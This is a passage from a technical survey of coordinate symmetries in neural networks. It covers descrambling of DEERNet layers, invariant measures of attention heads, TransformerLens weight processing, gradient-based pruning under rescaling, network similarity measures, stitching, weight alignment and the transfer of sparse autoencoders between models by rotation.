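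Keeley's version used only the activations and still found slightly distorted sine waves. Here the formula gives P = TUₐᵀ, where Uₐ contains the principal components of the activations, so the input directions become TUₐᵀV. These are close to waves only if V is close to Uₐ. Keeley's result therefore shows that the network's second layer reads the hidden activations roughly along their principal components.

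### Noise, initialisation and convolutions

Real inputs are rarely white, so Sule and colleagues also studied inputs made of a signal plus white noise of strength 1/α. As the noise grows, the descrambled matrix approaches TΣVᵀ, the result for whitened inputs. The signal causes an error proportional to α², so doubling the noise cuts the error to about a quarter. This result applies only when the noise is strong compared with the signal.

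Their next theorem includes training. It concerns two-layer networks without activation functions, under a set of assumptions that let researchers solve the course of gradient descent exactly. The weights then keep the form

W₁ = RΛ₁Vᵀ, W₂ = UΛ₂Rᵀ,

where V and U come from the training data, R is a rotation fixed by the random starting weights, and only the diagonal matrices Λ₁ and Λ₂ change during training. Descrambling the output side of each layer gives TΛ₁Vᵀ and TΛ₂Rᵀ. The first matrix reflects the data, but the second still contains R, an accident of initialisation.

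This leak does not affect the published reading of DEERNet's second layer, because Amey and colleagues descrambled that layer from its hidden side. In the linear model, the hidden-side descrambler is TRᵀ, which gives W₂(TRᵀ)ᵀ = UΛ₂Tᵀ. This replaces R, a random set of directions, with T, a set that the criterion determines.

Sule and colleagues conclude that for convolutional layers, which already have an order, descrambling with whitened inputs only permutes the neurons, but their derivation does not quite support this. They derive P = TΠᵀTᵀ, where Π is a permutation, and in the last step they treat this product as Πᵀ. The product reorders the frequencies, which is usually not the same as reordering the neurons.

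A ring of four neurons in which each neuron subtracts its neighbour's input from its own is a counterexample. A constant input gives zero, while the alternating input (1, −1, 1, −1) is doubled, which is the strongest response. The descrambler must therefore turn the alternating signal into a constant signal. No permutation can do this, because reordering a non-constant signal cannot make it constant. Descrambling would make this high-pass filter's main output look completely smooth. If a convolution's gain instead falls steadily with frequency, the strongest components are already the smoothest, and P can be the identity.

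### Four ways to compute the same picture

Since the criterion has many equally good solutions, different algorithms may return different descramblers. Sule and colleagues computed a descrambler for DEERNet's first layer in four ways. They used gradient search three times, once starting from P = I, once starting from P = T, and once with DᵀD replaced by the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues, and they also used the exact formula. For each result, they measured how much of the matrix's norm lay outside the output frequencies from −10 to 10.

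| Method | Share of the norm outside the band |
|---|---|
| No descrambling | 78.6% |
| Gradient search from P = I | 5.9% |
| Gradient search from P = T | 5.4% |
| Gradient search with diagonal matrix | 7.6% |
| Exact formula | 1.0% |

The four descramblers looked quite different, but multiplying each by W₁ gave nearly identical pictures. All had the interlocking waves, and nearly all had a clear notch at zero frequency. Sule and colleagues recommend the exact formula because its band has the sharpest edge.

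The formula also explains the differences in the table. The undecided angles only mix waves of the same frequency, so every exact solution places the 21 strongest components inside the band and should give the same figure. The higher figures suggest that the gradient searches stopped before they reached a minimum. Because exact solutions place the strongest components inside the band, its edge shows that 21 components carry about 99 per cent of the norm. It does not show that the layer removes fast oscillations from the measurement, because that depends on the input axis, which the descrambler does not change.

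### Is the notch filter an artefact?

The closed form gives a reason to suspect that some of the structure in a descrambled layer comes from the training data, as well as from the criterion. Suppose W is a random orthogonal matrix that has learned nothing, and let V be the matrix whose columns are the principal components v₁, …, vₙ of the inputs. The preactivations then have principal components Wv₁, …, Wvₙ, so the descrambled layer is T(WV)ᵀW = TVᵀ. This matrix displays the structure of the data in an orderly way, although W contains none of that structure.

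Sule and colleagues tested DEERNet's first layer for both kinds of artefact. In theory, if the network were linear and its training distributions were white, the input directions of W₁ would match the output directions of K, the matrix version of the DEER integral. They took the SVD of the trained W₁ and compared the Fourier transforms of its input directions with those of K's output directions. Both showed the cubic streaks, though W₁'s were noisier. Sule and colleagues conclude that the notch-filter reading is valid for part of W₁.

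This is the best available evidence that the first layer's structure is real. The SVD of W₁ uses neither D nor the dataset, so neither can have introduced the streaks after training. However, the comparison rests on the visual similarity of two plots. The theory behind it also does not strictly apply, because DEERNet contains tanh and because distance distributions are never negative, so they cannot have mean zero. But the streaks are in the weights whether or not the theory explains them.

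The test also shows that descrambling is unnecessary in this case. The input directions of the raw matrix already contain the notch and the cubic pattern, and descrambling only puts those directions in a convenient order for plotting.

### The replica and the hundred networks

The closed form changes what we can conclude from both checks that Amey and colleagues offered. Their 100 networks differed in shifts, signs and phases, which the criterion does not fix, since a shift around the ring is a coordinated change of all the phases. The waves on the hidden side would have agreed in any case, but the agreement on the input side shows that the networks arrived at similar matrices W₁ᵀW₁ from different random starting points.

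The filters in the hand-built replica follow patterns in the descrambled W₁. These patterns lie partly on the input axis, where a rotation cannot create them, so the replica partly tests a property of the network itself.

A stricter test would replace only the first layer's weights and keep the rest of the network. One could replace the descrambled matrix PW₁ with an idealised version that contains only the proposed filters and rearrangement, then multiply by Pᵀ to return to the original neurons. If the interpretation is right, the remaining layers should still produce accurate distances. The replica cannot test this because it replaces every layer.

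### Deeper networks again

Keeley descrambled the middle layers of networks with three to five layers from both sides, since neither side has a natural order. If L and R are the descramblers for the signals leaving and entering such a layer, the result is

LWRᵀ = T(UₒᵤₜᵀWUᵢₙ)Tᵀ.

If the layer turns each principal component of its input into the output component of the same rank, the matrix in brackets is diagonal. The descrambled layer then multiplies each wave by its own gain, as a convolution does. If we added more layers of the same form to the linear networks in Sule and colleagues' theorem, every middle layer would behave this way, whatever task the networks had learned.

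Keeley found this diagonal pattern in every middle layer and inferred that these layers perform a convolution that probably removes noise. The descrambling criterion may have produced the resemblance to a convolution. The pattern shows that the layers keep principal components largely separate, but not that they treat a signal the same way at every point in time, as a convolution would.

The phase changes in these layers also have a simpler explanation. The criterion does not determine the phase of each frequency on either side of the layer, so a difference between the two phases may be arbitrary. It also allows a reflection within each pair of waves, which exchanges positive and negative frequencies and so moves an entry in a Fourier plot from the diagonal to the opposite diagonal. Amey and colleagues had seen this mixture of diagonal and antidiagonal entries in their three-layer network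 and explained it as a bridge between the two pieces of O(n).

The negative determinant they cited cannot support this explanation, because swapping two neurons in the preceding hidden layer swaps two columns of the middle matrix, which reverses the sign of its determinant without changing the network's function.

### The choice of criterion, and larger networks

The derivation of P = TUᵀ does not require D to compute second derivatives, so any fixed matrix D gives the same formula with its own set of shapes. For any set of perpendicular unit vectors, we can construct a D that makes them the preferred shapes by giving the first vector the lowest penalty, the second a higher one, and so on. An analyst could therefore redraw the same layer in wavelets, polynomials or any other such family. For criteria of this type, a user who chooses the criterion also chooses what the hidden side will look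 like.

Smoothness also requires neurons to have meaningful neighbours, and in many networks they don't. For example, an image classifier's outputs might represent cats, lorries and teapots, which have no natural order, so a smooth curve across them would mean nothing.

Sule and colleagues name two further drawbacks, that the required interpretation may be nonlinear and that the pattern may extend across several layers. The formula uses the signals only through SSᵀ, so it cannot distinguish datasets with the same second-order statistics. For example, points spread evenly around a circle and a round cloud of points can have the same SSᵀ, although a single angle specifies a point on the circle but not in the cloud. The method also treats each layer separately, so it cannot detect an operation that two layers perform jointly through the tanh between them. Sule and colleagues suggest other criteria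 and other groups as remedies, but leave these to future work.

Descrambling appears to have had few later applications. Sule and colleagues reanalysed the two-layer DEERNet, and Keeley's thesis extended the method to five layers of the same kind of network. The speech network in the original work is the main example from another field. These examples do not show how the method would perform on a large image or language model.

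For a large layer, finding a suitable criterion is harder than the computation. With 4,096 neurons, the gradient search would have to adjust about 8.4 million numbers, but the exact formula needs only two eigendecompositions, which are routine at that size. A transformer's residual stream allows exact rotations, so a descrambler could be applied there as an actual change of weights. But the stream's coordinates have no natural order along which a signal could be smooth.

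## Which explanations of a network survive a change of coordinates?

An analyst can keep arbitrary coordinates out of an explanation by using only invariants. Another way is to convert the network to a standard form before studying it, much as we reduce 6/8 and 9/12 to 3/4 before comparing them.

### Query and key weights

These two attention heads compute the same scores on every input:

| | First head | Second head |
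|---|---|---|
| W_Q | [2, 0; 0, 1] | [10, 10; 0, 10] |
| W_K | [1, 0; 0, 3] | [0.2, 0; −0.2, 0.3] |
| Norm of W_Q | 2.24 | 17.3 |
| Norm of W_K | 3.16 | 0.41 |
| W_QᵀW_K | [2, 0; 0, 3] | [2, 0; 0, 3] |

We get the second head from the first by replacing W_Q with AW_Q and W_K with (Aᵀ)⁻¹W_K, where A = [5, 10; 0, 10]. In the first head, both matrices are diagonal and the key matrix has the larger norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In the second, neither matrix is diagonal, and the query matrix's norm is about 42 times the key matrix's. We can turn the query matrix into any invertible matrix M by choosing A = MW_Q⁻¹. So neither the size of W_Q nor a pattern in its entries is evidence about what the head does.

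In practice W_Q is a wide matrix, with perhaps 64 rows and 768 columns. Multiplying it by A mixes the rows but does not change the space they span. So if this head's queries do not depend on direction v of the residual stream in one copy, the same is true in every copy.

The products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V fully determine what an attention head without biases or RoPE does, but their entries depend on the axes of the residual stream. Rotating the stream by Q turns a product G into QGQᵀ, which changes its entries but preserves its norm, eigenvalues and singular values.

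François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, propose transformers that compute with invariants from the start, but they give no benchmark results. For example, if the rows of X are the tokens' activation vectors, the model would use XXᵀ, the table of inner products between tokens, which stays the same when all the vectors are rotated together. XXᵀ alone discards too much, because rotating the activations is a symmetry only if the weights rotate with them. If two tokens have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), exchanging their vectors leaves the table unchanged but changes the outputs of a layer that reads the first coordinate. François and Ravera also suggest XAXᵀ, which relates the activations to a learned weight matrix A.

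### Predicting a head's role from an invariant

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, tested whether an invariant can reveal what a head does without running the model. The test used models with RoPE, which rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on position. For two tokens at distance Δ, the score depends on the product

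G(Δ) = W_QᵀR(Δ)W_K.

Bento splits this into G(0), which compares only the tokens' content, and P(Δ) = G(Δ) − G(0), which adds the effect of position. The invariant is

ρ = average over Δ of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖G(0)‖²,

for Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. The distances double because RoPE's rotation speeds form a geometric sequence.

For a head of width 2 whose query and key matrices are both the identity, a rotation by an angle θ contributes 2(1 − cos θ) to this average. This is 2 at 90 degrees but only 0.0003 at 1 degree, so a head can have a low ρ if most of its weight is in slowly rotating pairs. If ρ is zero, position cannot affect the head's scores at the sampled distances on any input. A high ρ shows only that position could affect the scores, and it may not do so in practice.

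Induction heads continue repeated patterns. After "A B … A", they attend to the token that followed the first A, which makes B more likely. Bento measured how strongly each head does this on repeated random sequences and compared the result with ρ using the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

| Model | Parameters | Correlation of ρ with induction score | Range of ρ containing the ten strongest induction heads |
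|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 135 million | −0.74 | Lowest 14% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.1 billion | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.7 billion | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

It makes sense that induction heads have a low ρ, because they have to match content wherever it occurs. But ρ only narrows the search for them. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, so the lowest 30 per cent still contains about 300. Bento concludes that a low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. The results support the claim that it is not sufficient, but a correlation in four models cannot establish that it is necessary. Bento also does not compare ρ with simpler predictors, such as a head's layer.

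A second experiment used YaRN, a method that rescales RoPE's angles so that a model can handle longer texts. Applying YaRN to every head of Mistral-7B raised perplexity on 512-token texts from 7.63 to 19.37, while applying it only to the half of the heads with the highest ρ raised perplexity to 12.92. Changing fewer heads would probably do less damage whichever heads were chosen, so without a comparison with a random half we can't tell how much choosing them by ρ helped.

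Some function-preserving changes do alter ρ. Bento notes that adding the same amount to all of a token's attention scores leaves the softmax unchanged but can change ρ, and suggests that training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, limits the problem. Multiplying the normalisation gains into W_Q and W_K also preserves the function but generally changes both norms in the formula, so comparing values of ρ requires a convention about where the gains belong.

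### Standard forms in interpretability software

TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying transformers, provides such conventions. Its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* documentation lists these rewrites:

| Rewrite | Why the predictions stay the same |
|---|---|
| Multiply normalisation gains into the matrices that read the result | Scaling and then applying a matrix is the same as applying one combined matrix |
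| Subtract the mean from everything written to the residual stream | LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway |
| Subtract the average unembedding direction from every token's direction | Adding a constant to all token scores does not change the softmax |
| Combine the heads' value biases into one bias for the layer | Attention weights sum to one, so each value bias always adds the same vector |
| Replace attention matrices by factors from an SVD (off by default) | The head depends on the matrices only through their products |

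The first rewrite prevents errors in direct logit attribution, which measures how much a component adds to a token's score by multiplying the component's output by the token's unembedding direction. Suppose a component contributes (1, 1) after normalisation, the gains are 2 and 1, and the token's direction is (1, −1). The true contribution is 2 − 1 = 1, but an analyst who leaves out the gains gets 0. Centring the unembedding prevents a different mistake. A component that adds 5 to every token's score has no effect on the probabilities, but without centring it appears to support the correct answer.

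The SVD rewrite removes the freedom shown in the example of the two heads. If W_QᵀW_K = UΣVᵀ, the library's convention amounts to

W_Q = √Σ Uᵀ, W_K = √Σ Vᵀ.

Both heads then become W_Q = W_K = [0, 1.73; 1.41, 0], apart from signs. For values and outputs, the library instead puts all the singular values into W_V, so that W_O preserves lengths and the vector inside the head has the same length as the head's output.

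Each convention adds its own features. After conversion, the query and key matrices always have equal norms, so we learn nothing about the model from finding this. The rows of each matrix are always perpendicular, even if the head compares features whose directions aren't perpendicular. When two singular values are close, a tiny change in the weights can turn the singular directions by a large angle. For example, the singular directions of [1.001, 0; 0, 1] lie along the axes, but those of [1, 0.001; 0.001, 1] are at 45 degrees to them. In a model with RoPE, the query-key rewrite generally isn't a symmetry, because it preserves the product only at distance zero.

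The form is also incomplete, since none of these rewrites fixes the order of the neurons in feed-forward blocks or chooses axes for the residual stream. The right rewrites also depend on the architecture. Subtracting the mean from everything written to the residual stream would change the predictions of a model that uses RMSNorm, because RMSNorm does not subtract a mean. For the same reason, according to the documentation, the related step that centres the weights reading the normalised result should be turned off for such models.

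The library's older loading function made all but the last of these changes by default. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the new function keeps the original weights unless the user asks for processing. The library's *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* guide recommends processing for direct logit attribution and for studying the norms of residual vectors, but not for reproducing the original model's scores. Anyone who publishes a weight norm or residual norm therefore needs to state whether the model's weights were processed.

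Algebraically exact rewrites also cause rounding errors. These can matter in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. The library's *Special Cases* page warns that a small error can become large if it changes which block is selected, and suggests skipping the processing for these models.

### Normal forms for recurrent networks

An earlier project used standard forms to turn networks into programs. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state h from step to step. In the simplest case, the update and the output are

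hᵢ = Whᵢ₋₁ + Vxᵢ, yᵢ = Uhᵢ.

For any invertible A, replacing W by AWA⁻¹, V by AV and U by UA⁻¹ gives the same outputs.

Suppose the task is to add the last two numbers. The matrices W = [0, 1; 0, 0], V = [0; 1] and U = [1, 1] make the solution easy to read, because the state is (previous number, current number) and the output is the sum of its entries. After the change of coordinates A = [1, 2; 1, 1], the same network has W = [1, −1; 1, −1], V = [2; 1] and U = [0, 1], and it is no longer obvious that the network stores the last two numbers.

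Michaud and colleagues restored readable coordinates in five steps:

- **Whitening** the hidden states makes the next step's calculation more stable, although that step undoes the whitening.
- **Jordan form** makes W as close to diagonal as possible, with ones just above the diagonal where necessary. The readable W in the example is already in this form.
- **A Toeplitz transformation** uses the freedom that remains within each block of the Jordan form to simplify V.
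- **De-biasing** removes parts of the bias that W cancels and adjusts the output bias to compensate.
- **Quantisation** rounds weights that are within 0.01 of an integer. This is not a symmetry, because it can change the function slightly.

A small change in a matrix can abruptly change its Jordan form. If W = [0, 1; δ, 0] with δ = 0.0001, the Jordan form is diagonal, with entries 0.01 and −0.01, and converting the hidden state to the new coordinates multiplies one of its numbers by 50. At δ = 0, W is already in Jordan form and needs no conversion. In a trained network δ is never exactly zero, so Michaud and colleagues treated values below 0.7 as zero when choosing the coordinates. The structure they display therefore depends partly on this tolerance.

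After these steps, their program looked for bits or integers in the hidden states and searched for formulas that reproduced the updates. The networks had learned all 62 tasks perfectly, and the program produced correct Python code for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 of the tasks from examples, but failed on 13 of the 32 that the program solved. Checking the Python code against data tested the interpretation in a way that a readable matrix alone could not. The result does not show how much the normal forms contributed.

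### Gradients as measures of importance

Engineers often estimate a component's importance from the gradient of the loss with respect to its weights, and may remove the components with the smallest gradients so that the model needs less compute to run. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested whether such decisions stay the same when a network is rewritten without changing the function it computes.

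Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c doesn't change what the head computes, but it divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. If the gradients have norms 3 and 4, their combined norm is 5. With c = 10, the norms become 0.3 and 40, and the combined norm rises to about 40. A method that uses this norm to measure importance would therefore rate the same head about eight times as important.

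Kim proves that rescaling heads in this way can produce any ranking, provided all the gradients are non-zero. Rescaling can raise each head's score without limit, so we can leave the head we want ranked last unchanged, raise the next one above it, and continue up the list.

Kim rescaled each head by a different factor, checked that the model's predictions stayed the same, and recomputed the scores. The main tests covered 66 cases, each involving one layer of a language classifier.

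| Score | Median overlap of the three top-ranked heads | Median factor by which the average score changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1/3 | 2.98 |
| Effect of a gradient step on the product of the two matrices | 1/3 | 16.84 |
| Gradient norm times weight norm | 1 | 1.00 |
| Gradient norm after balancing the two matrices | 1 | about 1 |
| Effect of removing the head on the output | 1 | about 1 |

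An overlap of 1/3 is little better than chance, since two random choices of three heads from 12 overlap by 1/4 on average. The rescaling also changed a median of 20.8 per cent of decisions about clipping, which limits the influence of individual training examples by shrinking their largest gradients.

Changing coordinates had the largest effect on accuracy after pruning in an ELECTRA model that judges whether film reviews are positive. Kim removed the 22 heads with the smallest gradients, once from the original model and once from a copy rewritten in different coordinates. The two sets of removed heads differed in four heads. The pruned original reached 50.92 per cent accuracy, close to guessing, while the pruned copy reached 94.84 per cent. The coordinates produced by training were therefore worse than the new ones for choosing which heads to prune.

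Kim chose the rescaling factors, and ordinary models are less unbalanced than the ones Kim rescaled. In eight public models, factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance the paired matrices. Milder rescaling still changed accuracy after pruning by 17.89 percentage points on a paraphrase-detection task, but by less than one point on the film reviews. Larger imbalances can also arise in practice, because some compression methods rescale or rotate weights before a later step computes gradients.

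Gradients with respect to the input depend only on the function the network computes, so attribution methods based on them don't have this problem. Some pruning methods multiply each weight by its gradient, which cancels a common scaling factor. However, balancing or multiplying norms corrects only for overall factors, so a general matrix A can still change the result.

Kim also derives an importance score for the low-rank products BA that engineers use to fine-tune models. A change of basis does not affect this score. It measures the importance of the whole product but does not score individual columns of B or rows of A, because a change of basis can mix the columns with each other and the rows with each other. The product alone therefore does not determine a ranking of the columns.

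An invariant score can still be unhelpful. After the matrices were balanced, pruning removed the same heads from the original and rewritten models in all 14 whole-model tests, but removing those heads could still harm accuracy. For some questions, a coordinate-dependent gradient is the right measurement. *Architecture Before the Formula* (Rosario Freytes, 2026) argues that networks with the same function may behave differently under further training. Someone who wants to know how a particular copy will train needs that copy's gradients.

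### Defining interpretability by symmetries

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that existing definitions of interpretability are too informal to test. They hypothesise that four conditions, which they call symmetries, are enough to define interpretability.

Consider a model that receives a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image of two lamps and outputs 1 if exactly one lamp is lit.

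- **Inference equivariance** requires that the user can predict the output. Describing the image in the user's terms and then applying the user's mental model must give the same answer as running the network and translating its output.
- **Information invariance** requires a much smaller description that keeps everything relevant to the output. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images, too many to check one by one, but only four combinations of lit and unlit lamps.
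- **Concept-closure invariance** requires the model's concepts to match the user's. The model's variable for "left lamp lit" must apply to the same images as the user's phrase.
- **Structural invariance** requires the model to have a form that the user can reason about. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for an unlit one. A user who thinks only in weighted sums cannot represent "exactly one", but a user who can also handle a term like max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) can, because x₁ + x₂ − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 in exactly the right cases.

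These four conditions are not symmetries in the sense of a group acting on weights. The translation from pixels to lamps discards information, so we cannot undo it. Whether a model meets the conditions also depends on the user. A ReLU network has its rescaling symmetries whatever it has learned, but it can fail all four conditions. The conditions also don't determine which weight coordinates to use. Inference equivariance, for example, concerns only inputs and outputs, so it holds either for every network on an orbit or for none.

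Under this strict definition, Barbiero and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders fail structural invariance, because the network's path from concepts to outputs can have any form. The four conditions may not capture everything people mean by interpretability, an objection they answer by saying that others could extend the list. Allowing extensions makes the framework more flexible but weakens the claim that these four are enough.

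Joshi and colleagues object in their paper on causality in interpretability research that the framework doesn't explain how violating a condition leads to a particular failure of an existing method. They also describe a "streetlight effect", in which researchers who look only for structure that fits human concepts may miss other structure that affects the model's behaviour. Their summary of the proposal, however, describes explanations that stay the same when an internal description changes without affecting behaviour. This property is closer to invariance under weight symmetries than to the four user-dependent conditions.

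The later paper *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) bears on both objections, though it may not have been intended as a reply. It reduces the four conditions to three and gives a numerical measure of how far each is violated. The model's concepts must increase when the user's do, the output must not change unless a concept does, and the output must depend on the concepts in a form the user can handle. Only the second condition fits the usual idea of a symmetry. The transformations that increase a concept do not form a group, because a group must include the transformation that changes nothing.

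Violations of the second condition are measured by comparing the directions in which small input changes affect the output with those in which they affect the concepts. For one concept and one output, the violation is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the concept's gradient is (1, 0) and the output's is (3, 4), the violation is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.

A positive violation shows that the output depends on something outside the user's vocabulary, though not on what, which partly addresses the worry about the streetlight effect. However, a low violation is easy to get with a large vocabulary, because the violation is zero for any model if the concepts' gradients span every input direction. The other objection still stands, because a measured violation does not by itself predict which interpretability method will fail, or how.

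## How can two networks be compared if their coordinates are arbitrary?

Two networks trained from different random weights may differ in their coordinates, in what they compute, or both. To measure their similarity, researchers usually run both on the same inputs and compare the activations. Any score computed this way stays the same under some transformations of the activations, and these transformations form a group.

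### Three layers, four scores

Suppose three networks each have a layer of two neurons. We record the activations on four inputs and subtract each neuron's mean:

- X: (5, 0), (0, 5), (−5, 0), (0, −5)
- Y: (4, 3), (−3, 4), (−4, −3), (3, −4)
- Z: (10, 0), (0, 5), (−10, 0), (0, −5)

Y is X rotated by about 37 degrees, and Z is X with the first neuron's activations doubled.

| Measure | Changes it ignores | X and Y | X and Z |
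|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | Any invertible matrix: GL(n) | 1 | 1 |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Rotations, reflections and a common scale | 1 | 0.86 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is identical) | Rotations and reflections: O(n) | 0 | 7.07 |
| Correlation of matched neurons | Reorderings and each neuron's positive scale | 0.8 | 1 |

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of one network's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search for sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Linear CKA compares the tables of inner products between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection that best maps one set of activations onto the other. If X and Z are matrices with one row per input, the squared distance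 that remains is

‖X‖² + ‖Z‖² − 2 · (sum of the singular values of XᵀZ) = 100 + 250 − 2 · 150 = 50.

The last measure pairs each neuron with one neuron in the other network so that the average correlation is as high as possible.

CKA and Procrustes rate Y as closer to X, while neuron matching rates Z as closer. The right measure depends on the layer. In a hidden ReLU layer, doubling a neuron is a parameter symmetry and a general rotation isn't. In a residual stream with RMSNorm, a general rotation is a symmetry and doubling a single coordinate isn't.

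Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, sort more than thirty similarity measures by which changes each one ignores. They conclude that a measure should ignore exactly those changes that make no difference to whether the analyst considers two layers equivalent. At a network's output, for example, a measure should not ignore reorderings, because it would then treat a confident "cat" and a confident "lorry" as the same answer.

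Maithra Raghu and colleagues argued that comparisons should ignore all invertible linear transformations, the group GL(n), since the next linear layer could undo them. Simon Kornblith and colleagues objected that GL(n) is too large. If a layer has more neurons than test inputs, weighted sums of its neurons can usually produce any pattern across those inputs, so CCA gives nearly every pair of networks a perfect score. They added that training is not invariant to invertible transformations in general, and recommended ignoring only orthogonal ones. Raghu and colleagues had used a variant of CCA that first keeps only the principal components carrying 99 per cent of the variance. Because the choice of components depends on the neurons' scales, this variant ignores rotations but not all of GL(n).

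Strict neuron matching requires layers of equal width. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, removed this restriction by letting one neuron match fractions of several others. They used the measure to test whether networks with different initial weights converge on similar individual neurons or only on similar subspaces with arbitrarily rotated axes. They gradually rotated one network's axes, tracked the matching score, and concluded that the axes in deep hidden layers are not arbitrary.

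### Stitching two networks together

We can also compare two networks by testing whether the later layers of one work with the activations of the other. In a stitching experiment, researchers freeze two trained networks, connect the early layers of the first to the later layers of the second through a small map, and train only that map. The stitching penalty is the average accuracy of the two original networks minus the accuracy of the combined network.

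The kind of map allowed determines what the test can show. If two networks differ only by elements of the intertwiner group, a map from the matching group can join them without losing accuracy. The intertwiner group consists of the linear changes made before an activation function that another linear change can undo after it. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on 32 pairs of small convolutional networks that classified about 91 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. They stitched the networks together after each ReLU, using maps that acted only on channels, the convolutional counterpart of neurons.

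With an arbitrary linear map plus a constant, the stitched networks nearly matched the originals. With only reordering and positive rescaling, the penalty was clearly larger but stayed below about 10 percentage points at all but one layer. This penalty rose up to the third activation layer and fell at the last one. Low-rank linear maps did worse than reordering and rescaling, even though they have more adjustable numbers. For a layer with n channels, even a rank-one map has 2n − 1, compared with n scaling factors.

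Reordering and rescaling therefore account for much, but not all, of the difference between independently trained networks. The remaining penalty may partly reflect an imperfect search for the best ordering, because Godfrey and colleagues had to relax that search into a continuous problem. The success of general linear maps is also weaker evidence of similarity than it may seem. Training fits the map to the classification task, so the map can select the information the later layers need even if the two networks arrange the rest differently.

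Godfrey and colleagues also compared the activations directly with two Procrustes scores, on which 1 means a perfect match:

| | Layer 3 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best reordering, after rescaling each channel | 0.621 | 0.443 |
| Best rotation or reflection | 0.772 | 0.509 |

The first score is 1 − √((1 − c)/2), where c is the average cosine similarity between matched channels. So c is about 0.71 at layer 3 and 0.38 at layer 10. O(n) contains every reordering and many other transformations that can improve the fit, so the higher orthogonal scores don't show that the networks differ by rotations.

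A related method, which needs no trained map, describes each activation vector by its cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference activations, called anchors. With anchors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), and rotating the vector and the anchors together doesn't change these similarities. *Relative Representations* (García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues, 2024) first divides each neuron's activations by their standard deviation. The similarities then stay the same when neurons are reordered or rescaled separately, but can change under general rotations. This version improved stitching between text models for different languages.

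One argument is that allowing only reorderings of coordinates, instead of all rotations, loses little in high dimensions, because some reordering of a random vector's coordinates closely approximates any rotation of it. But the reordering depends on the vector. Comparing two networks requires a single reordering that approximates the rotation for a whole dataset, and there may not be one.

### Aligning the weights

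If two networks share coordinates, we can also average their weights. Without alignment, averaging two networks that compute the same function can produce a network that computes a different one. Consider the two-neuron network from the first section, with incoming weights (2, 2) and (1, −1) and outgoing weights 1 and 5. Averaging it with a copy whose neurons are in the opposite order gives two identical neurons, each with incoming weights (1.5, 0.5) and outgoing weight 3. On input (3, 1), the averaged network outputs 30, while the original outputs 18.

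Researchers measure this effect by the loss barrier, the largest amount by which the loss of a weighted average of the two networks exceeds the same weighted average of their losses. In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues reduced the barrier to zero for some image networks by reordering neurons. Theus and colleagues extended the approach to transformers. They reordered feed-forward neurons and attention heads, compared heads by their query-key and value-output products, and applied one orthogonal matrix to the whole residual stream.

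| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Small GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned, with only reorderings of the stream | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned, with rotations of the stream | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The learned alignments minimise the training loss of the averaged network, so they use data and an explicit search for a low barrier. Comparing the last two rows shows that the larger group matters. Learning left the reorderings found by weight matching almost unchanged and mainly adjusted the rotation. That rotation was far from the identity, with eigenvalues spread almost evenly around the unit circle, as in a random rotation.

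### Moving a sparse autoencoder between networks

A random rotation between residual streams would matter for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained an SAE on one transformer and applied it to others that differed only in their random starting weights. McCann did this with two-layer toy transformers that track nested brackets of three kinds, and with nine public versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model.

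The measure was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always predicting the average activation, and negative for anything worse. McCann then fitted one Procrustes rotation R between the two models' activations on a single batch, applied it, and ran the same SAE again.

| | Toy, shared input and output weights | Toy, fully independent | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 104,448 | 104,448 | 71 million |
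| Width of the residual stream | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| Explained variance without rotation | Negative at every internal site | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |

In Pythia, the unrotated values were negative from the output of the third layer onwards. The method also helped between checkpoints from the same training run. An SAE trained on an early Pythia checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 on the final checkpoint without rotation and 0.73 with it, though McCann tested only one pair of checkpoints at one layer.

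The restored reconstruction shows that a transformation preserving all lengths and angles is enough for one model's SAE to reconstruct the other model's activations. McCann also notes that R is exactly orthogonal, but this is not a finding, because a Procrustes fit always returns an orthogonal matrix.

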